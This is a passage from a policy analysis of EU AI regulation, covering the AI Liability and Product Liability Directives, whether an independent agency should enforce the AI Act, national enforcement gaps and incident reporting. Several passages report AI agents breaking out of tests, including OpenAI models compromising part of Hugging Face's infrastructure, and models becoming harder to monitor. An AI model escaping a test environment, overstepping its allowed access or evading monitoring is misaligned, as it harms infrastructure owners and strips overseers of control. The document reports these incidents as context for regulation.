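Liability is the part of the exchange that most needs testing, because it compensates people only after they are harmed and prevents harm only to the extent that companies expect to pay. Suppose a biased hiring tool costs each wrongly rejected applicant €5,000, and one in fifty sues and wins. The provider then expects to pay €100 per victim, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that to prevent a €5,000 loss. Economists have long argued that when victims are unlikely to sue or companies can't afford to pay, rules set in advance work better than lawsuits.

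An applicant who does sue has to prove that the software caused her rejection. She may not know how the software ranked her, and the employer can reply that it would have rejected her anyway. In 2022 the Commission tried to make this easier with its proposed AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's breach of its duties had influenced the system's output. The claimant would still have had to show the breach and show that the output caused her loss.

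The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. This left a gap in the AI Act. According to Tech Policy Press' *Europe Is Looking to Water Down AI Protections*, the Act's limited provisions on redress were justified by the expectation that the directive would add to them. An organisation can still sue on behalf of many people, but such cases are expensive and hard to fund. Meyers regretted the withdrawal because the directive, though it might have made the rules more complex, could have clarified which companies along the supply chain were responsible for what.

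The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

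This would help the worker hit by the forklift far more than the rejected applicant. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial losses. Wachter (2024) had criticised the EU's liability plans for concentrating on material harm and ignoring bias and financial losses caused by faulty AI. The applicant can still bring a discrimination claim against the employer. EU equality law shifts the burden of proof once she has facts that suggest discrimination, but those facts are hard to get.

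The two halves of Mariniello's exchange, lighter duties before release and liability afterwards, depend on each other. The AI Act's ex-ante duties include keeping logs and technical documentation, which a court would later need as evidence. If lighter duties meant fewer records, victims would find it harder to win their cases and liability would be much less effective. The exchange makes more sense if companies still have to keep records and get relief from other duties.

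In *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability*, the think tank CEPA warns that the meantime could bring both high compliance costs, mostly for small European firms, and weak redress for many victims. CEPA adds that agreeing on common EU rules will be hard once national governments have written their own.

The question of AI liability returned to the European Parliament in autumn 2026, after the incidents with AI agents. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a Socialist member from Italy, about the gaps left by the withdrawn directive and the case for a new European approach. Agreement looks distant. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by late October the idea had divided the centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. A Green member pointed out that nobody calls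 a phone charger innovative when it explodes in their house. The new Product Liability Directive already covers that kind of harm, including when AI causes it. It would be harder for a new proposal to cover the losses that the directive leaves out, such as missing out on a job.

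## Choosing who enforces the Act and giving them information

Stronger monitoring after release only helps if someone is willing and able to act on the findings. In the policy brief that Bruegel published on 5 March 2026, Mariniello asked whether the Commission should keep its powers to enforce the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), or whether an independent EU agency should take them over. He recommended an agency for the DSA, which makes online platforms deal with illegal and harmful content, but not yet for the AI Act.

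### Too little enforcement or too much

The EU treaties created the Commission as a technocratic body that would integrate the single market. It now also pursues political goals in climate, technology, trade and defence. Mariniello thinks these goals could distort its enforcement of the AI Act. The Commission might be too lenient with American companies because the US government has demanded concessions on digital rules in return for lower steel tariffs. Or it might punish foreign companies unfairly, in the false belief that this would make Europe less dependent on their technology. The Act makes both possible because the "systemic risks" that developers of the most capable models must reduce are still poorly defined.

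Mariniello says the Commission yielded to US threats when it suspended a planned digital levy in 2021 and weakened a cloud certification scheme in 2024. But these were decisions about which rules to write, so an independent enforcer wouldn't have prevented them. His evidence of protectionism is that, by his count, the phrase "protect European" appeared in Commission documents on digital policy an average of four times a year in 2000–2019 and 48 times a year in 2020–2025. This evidence is weak because the phrase could refer to European consumers as easily as to European companies.

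Mariniello admits there is no evidence yet that the Commission has enforced any of the three laws incorrectly. When he wrote, the Commission had issued only three infringement decisions under the two platform laws, against Apple, Meta and X, and it couldn't yet enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Under-enforcement is also hard to detect, because outsiders rarely have the information to show that the Commission should have opened a case. He therefore argues that incorrect enforcement is a risk, and cites a study of American banks in which regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied them. But lobbying by a regulated company is a different kind of pressure from a foreign government's tariff threat.

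### What independence would change

His models are two existing EU agencies. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises credit rating agencies, among others, and the new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) will supervise 40 large financial groups. Both can investigate companies directly and fine them. Their leaders serve fixed terms and can be removed only for serious misconduct or if they can no longer do the job. Both collect fees from the companies they supervise, which makes it harder for politicians to threaten their budgets. The EU's Court of Justice can overturn their decisions.

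The research on whether independence improves enforcement is mixed. Mariniello cites Koop and Jordana's literature survey, in which studies of utility and financial regulators found either a positive effect or none. Koop and Hanretty compared competition authorities in 30 OECD countries and found that formally independent ones had a better reputation for quality, as did larger ones. Two other studies found that the benefit disappeared when governments granted independence on paper but kept some control. Mariniello's conclusion that delegation "would greatly improve" EU digital enforcement is stronger than these results justify.

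Mariniello explains the value of independence with a game between the EU and the United States. The EU decides whether to enforce its rules against American companies, and the US decides whether to impose tariffs. He uses letters for the payoffs, so the numbers here are illustrative. Enforcement raises the EU's payoff by 3 and lowers the US's by 1, while a trade war lowers the EU's by 5 and the US's by 2.

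| | US imposes tariffs | US imposes no tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | EU −2, US −3 | EU 3, US −1 |
| EU doesn't enforce | EU −5, US −2 | EU 0, US 0 |

Normally, the EU does better by enforcing, whether or not the US imposes tariffs, and the US does better without tariffs, whether or not the EU enforces. So the EU enforces, the US doesn't impose tariffs, and the payoffs are 3 for the EU and −1 for the US.

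Now suppose the US credibly commits to impose tariffs whenever the EU enforces, even though this hurts American interests too. The EU then gets −2 if it enforces and 0 if it doesn't, so it stops enforcing and the US doesn't have to impose the tariffs.

In the third case, an independent agency makes the decision and the Commission can't call it off, which removes the bottom row of the table. Tariffs would take the US from −1 to −3 and gain it nothing. If the US responds to that loss, it drops the tariffs and the EU gets its 3 again. The EU gains bargaining power by giving up its ability to retreat, which Mariniello called "burning the bridge" in his September 2025 article for Bruegel.

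But if the US retaliates anyway, the EU ends up at −2, whereas backing down would have left it at 0. With these numbers, an agency that can't back down benefits the EU on average only if the chance of retaliation is below 60%. Mariniello expects retaliation to become untenable over time because it gives the US its worst outcome. But he also points out that the tariffs the US imposed on Canada and Mexico in 2025 caused significant losses to American manufacturers. A government willing to accept such losses might keep retaliating for years.

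His real-world example is Ofcom, the British communications regulator. The US State Department threatened the UK with retaliation in January 2026 after Ofcom opened an investigation into X. He considers the threat empty because the British government doesn't control Ofcom's investigations. The same reasoning would apply to an EU agency's individual cases, but the US could still demand changes to the law, which politicians would continue to control. The game also assumes that every enforcement action is good for the EU, so it leaves out over-enforcement.

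### Whether EU law allows it

A new agency would require new legislation, and its powers would have to satisfy the *Meroni doctrine*, a limit on delegation that the EU's top court established in a 1958 case about the European Coal and Steel Community. The court held that the EU's executive could give outside bodies clearly defined technical tasks under close supervision, but not broad discretion over policy.

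The court relaxed this limit in 2014, when it ruled on the United Kingdom's challenge to ESMA's powers over short selling (betting that a price will fall). It decided that an agency may exercise some discretion if objective criteria constrain its decisions and judges can review them. Ten years later, legislators created AMLA with the power to select risky institutions, supervise them and fine them. Mariniello thinks this confirms that EU law now allows substantial delegation.

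Applied to the AI Act, the doctrine would divide the AI Office's current work. Requesting documents from a developer and testing its model are technical tasks that an agency could probably take over. Deciding that a model poses systemic risk, or that its developer has done enough to reduce it, takes more judgement. The Commission could therefore keep the power of designation, as Mariniello suggested in 2025 for large platforms.

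Bruegel's newsletter from that week, *How can a political European Commission be an effective digital watchdog?* (2026), mentions legal hurdles for both the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act. In the brief, Mariniello considers the legal risk lower for the AI Act because checking products against set requirements involves little discretion. His main reasons for leaving the AI Act with the Commission are practical.

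### Why the AI Act would have to wait

The DSA is under the most political pressure because it affects speech. A US congressional committee called it a foreign censorship threat in 2025, and Poland's president vetoed the national law implementing it in January 2026. Its obligations are also fairly stable, and the Commission's guidelines increasingly specify what platforms must do. So an agency would bring large benefits with limited drawbacks.

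The AI Act's rules are still changing. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no provisions on general-purpose models, and legislators hurriedly added them after the release of ChatGPT. The Commission then proposed amending the Act before it fully applied. AI Office staff help to draft such proposals, so moving them to an agency would deprive the Commission of their expertise when it most needs it. Mariniello leaves open delegating enforcement once the rules settle.

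This is narrower than his position in September 2025, when he wanted a single European Digital Authority to enforce all three laws. He acknowledged that a separate agency would have less influence on legislation, but thought the external pressure on the Commission was serious enough to outweigh any downside. Six months later, he considered the agency's more limited influence decisive for the AI Act.

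The revised position is more careful, but it could postpone an AI agency indefinitely, because AI will probably keep changing and Mariniello's own June 2026 proposal would reopen the Act's main obligations. The Commission could also consult an agency's experts when it drafts laws, though that would work less well than employing them itself.

The Act requires the Commission to assess in 2029 how enforcement is organised and whether the EU needs an agency, so the Commission will be judging whether to give up its own powers. Mariniello expects a DSA agency to take three to four years to set up, using AMLA as his benchmark. On a similar schedule, an AI agency recommended in 2029 could hardly be working before the mid-2030s.

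### A single agency for digital rules

Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, and Maria Koomen, an independent analyst, want to go further and create a single Digital Enforcement Agency. Bertuzzi describes their September 2026 plan in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*. Like Mariniello, they object to the Commission enforcing digital laws while it negotiates trade deals. They cite media reports that the EU's trade commissioner lobbied to delay an antitrust penalty against Google to protect a truce with the US.

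They are also trying to solve the problem of how to divide work between the EU and its member states, which Mariniello's brief explicitly sets aside. They count more than 171 digital laws and 315 regulatory bodies, many of which lack the staff, expertise or independence to act consistently. A single agency could help a rejected job applicant who doesn't know whether to complain to a national authority or the AI Office.

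The plan would start with a temporary cooperation forum and create the agency in the medium term. The agency would become fully independent only after a reform of the EU treaties, which every member state must agree to. Mariniello's DSA agency would need only ordinary legislation, not treaty reform.

Resistance is likely well before the third step, because governments have been reluctant to give up regulatory powers or pay for an expensive new body. Koomen argues that negotiations over the EU's next long-term budget offer a rare chance to fund one, and that the next chance will come in seven years. But the plan would move AI enforcement while the rules are still changing, which Mariniello now advises against.

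### Who has the staff

An independent enforcer could still have too few staff. Koop and Hanretty's finding about larger authorities suggests that size matters too, but Mariniello's brief estimates staffing only for the DSA. Scaling down from AMLA, he puts the number needed to supervise 21 very large platforms and search engines at 200 to 250 people.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the AI Office has 145 staff in six teams. Of them, 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget, which would bring the total to 183. The AI Office depends on that budget more than the DSA's enforcers do, because the largest platforms pay an annual supervisory fee while providers of general-purpose models pay none.

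National authorities are further behind. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, found on 17 June 2026 that nine of the 27 member states had designated both of the authorities the Act requires:

| Status in June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both authorities designated | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| Partly settled (draft law, announcement or one authority) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
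| No authority designated | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

The European Commission's official list, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, looks worse. In April 2026 it had eight contact points, three of which were still awaiting a final national decision. The entries for Denmark and Finland were blank although both countries had already passed laws naming their authorities, so the list understates what governments have done. The Commission can start infringement proceedings against countries that miss the deadline.

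A country may formally name its supervisors and still leave some duties without one. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark still had no national supervisor, although a Danish law had named three a year earlier. The discrepancy may be because the law didn't cover the transparency duties that had just started to apply.

The Act also requires governments to give their authorities adequate money, staff and infrastructure, but neither list includes budgets or staff numbers. Cullen International (2026), a regulatory research firm, found that nine of the 19 countries it surveyed had given enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators. Those regulators know how to supervise technology companies, but most would have to learn how employers select staff before they could judge a CV-ranking tool. They have until December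 2027, when the high-risk duties begin, to learn this, but the bans and transparency duties need enforcing now.

### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining them, when the AI Office sent formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents model providers, describes the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The formal requests ended that period. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models.

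The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can repeat the request and then fine the company. It can also evaluate a model itself, order changes and, as a last resort, fine the company up to 3% of its annual turnover.

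In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the agents that had broken out of tests. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

No formal investigation had begun by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing proceedings against both companies and could open them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Act's exemption for research may be an obstacle, but Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk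 properly during internal research.

It is not yet clear from this record whether political pressure is distorting enforcement. A regulator would gather information before opening a difficult first case whether it was being cautious or wanted to avoid a dispute with Washington. The €890 million fine on Google that the Commission announced in July under the Digital Markets Act is evidence that it doesn't always yield to pressure. Trump responded to the fine by accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies.

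Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society and two other organisations identify a different weakness: the most demanding duties on model developers depend on what the companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including how much computing power a company has used. Without that ability, an independent agency would also have to trust the companies' declarations.

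### Sharing information about failures

On 9 November 2026 Mariniello proposed a global compact on AI incident reporting, led by Europe. According to Bruegel's summary, a "common floor" for sharing information on AI failures would improve safety and help offset major risks.

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and developers of models with systemic risk to report theirs to the AI Office. The Commission published draft guidelines and a reporting template for high-risk systems in September 2025. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains that the draft gives providers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Violations of fundamental rights count only if they are serious and affect many people. If a CV ranker systematically rejected older applicants, its provider would probably have to report it, but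 one unfair rejection wouldn't qualify. The provider would first have to notice the pattern, which individual applicants can't see.

The Hugging Face case is a good argument for common minimum requirements for reporting incidents. In July, OpenAI's models got out of a test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company told the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report, but that it may not require one for future incidents. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the incident fell below their state's threshold for mandatory reporting. An authority in one country could therefore miss a failure that companies had to report in another.

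Reporting an incident also doesn't guarantee that anyone finds its cause. GovAI points out that the EU doesn't require an independent outside investigation. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, the draft guidelines also assume that one system fails on one occasion, although some serious harm may build up through interactions between several systems. A common floor that copied the EU's rules would have the same problems.

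Mariniello's proposal can build on some existing work. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers 29 criteria for describing an incident, which countries can adapt to their own laws. In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for sharing reports of failures and near misses across borders, as EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reported. The EU has also backed an initiative by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries had signed it by early October, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

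The United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, may be the hardest country to bring in. The Trump administration opposes international AI regulation. A voluntary scheme would be easier to join, but it would still rely on companies choosing to disclose their failures. European officials hope for more support from Congress after the Democrats won both chambers in November, though Commission President von der Leyen expects talks on global rules to take time.
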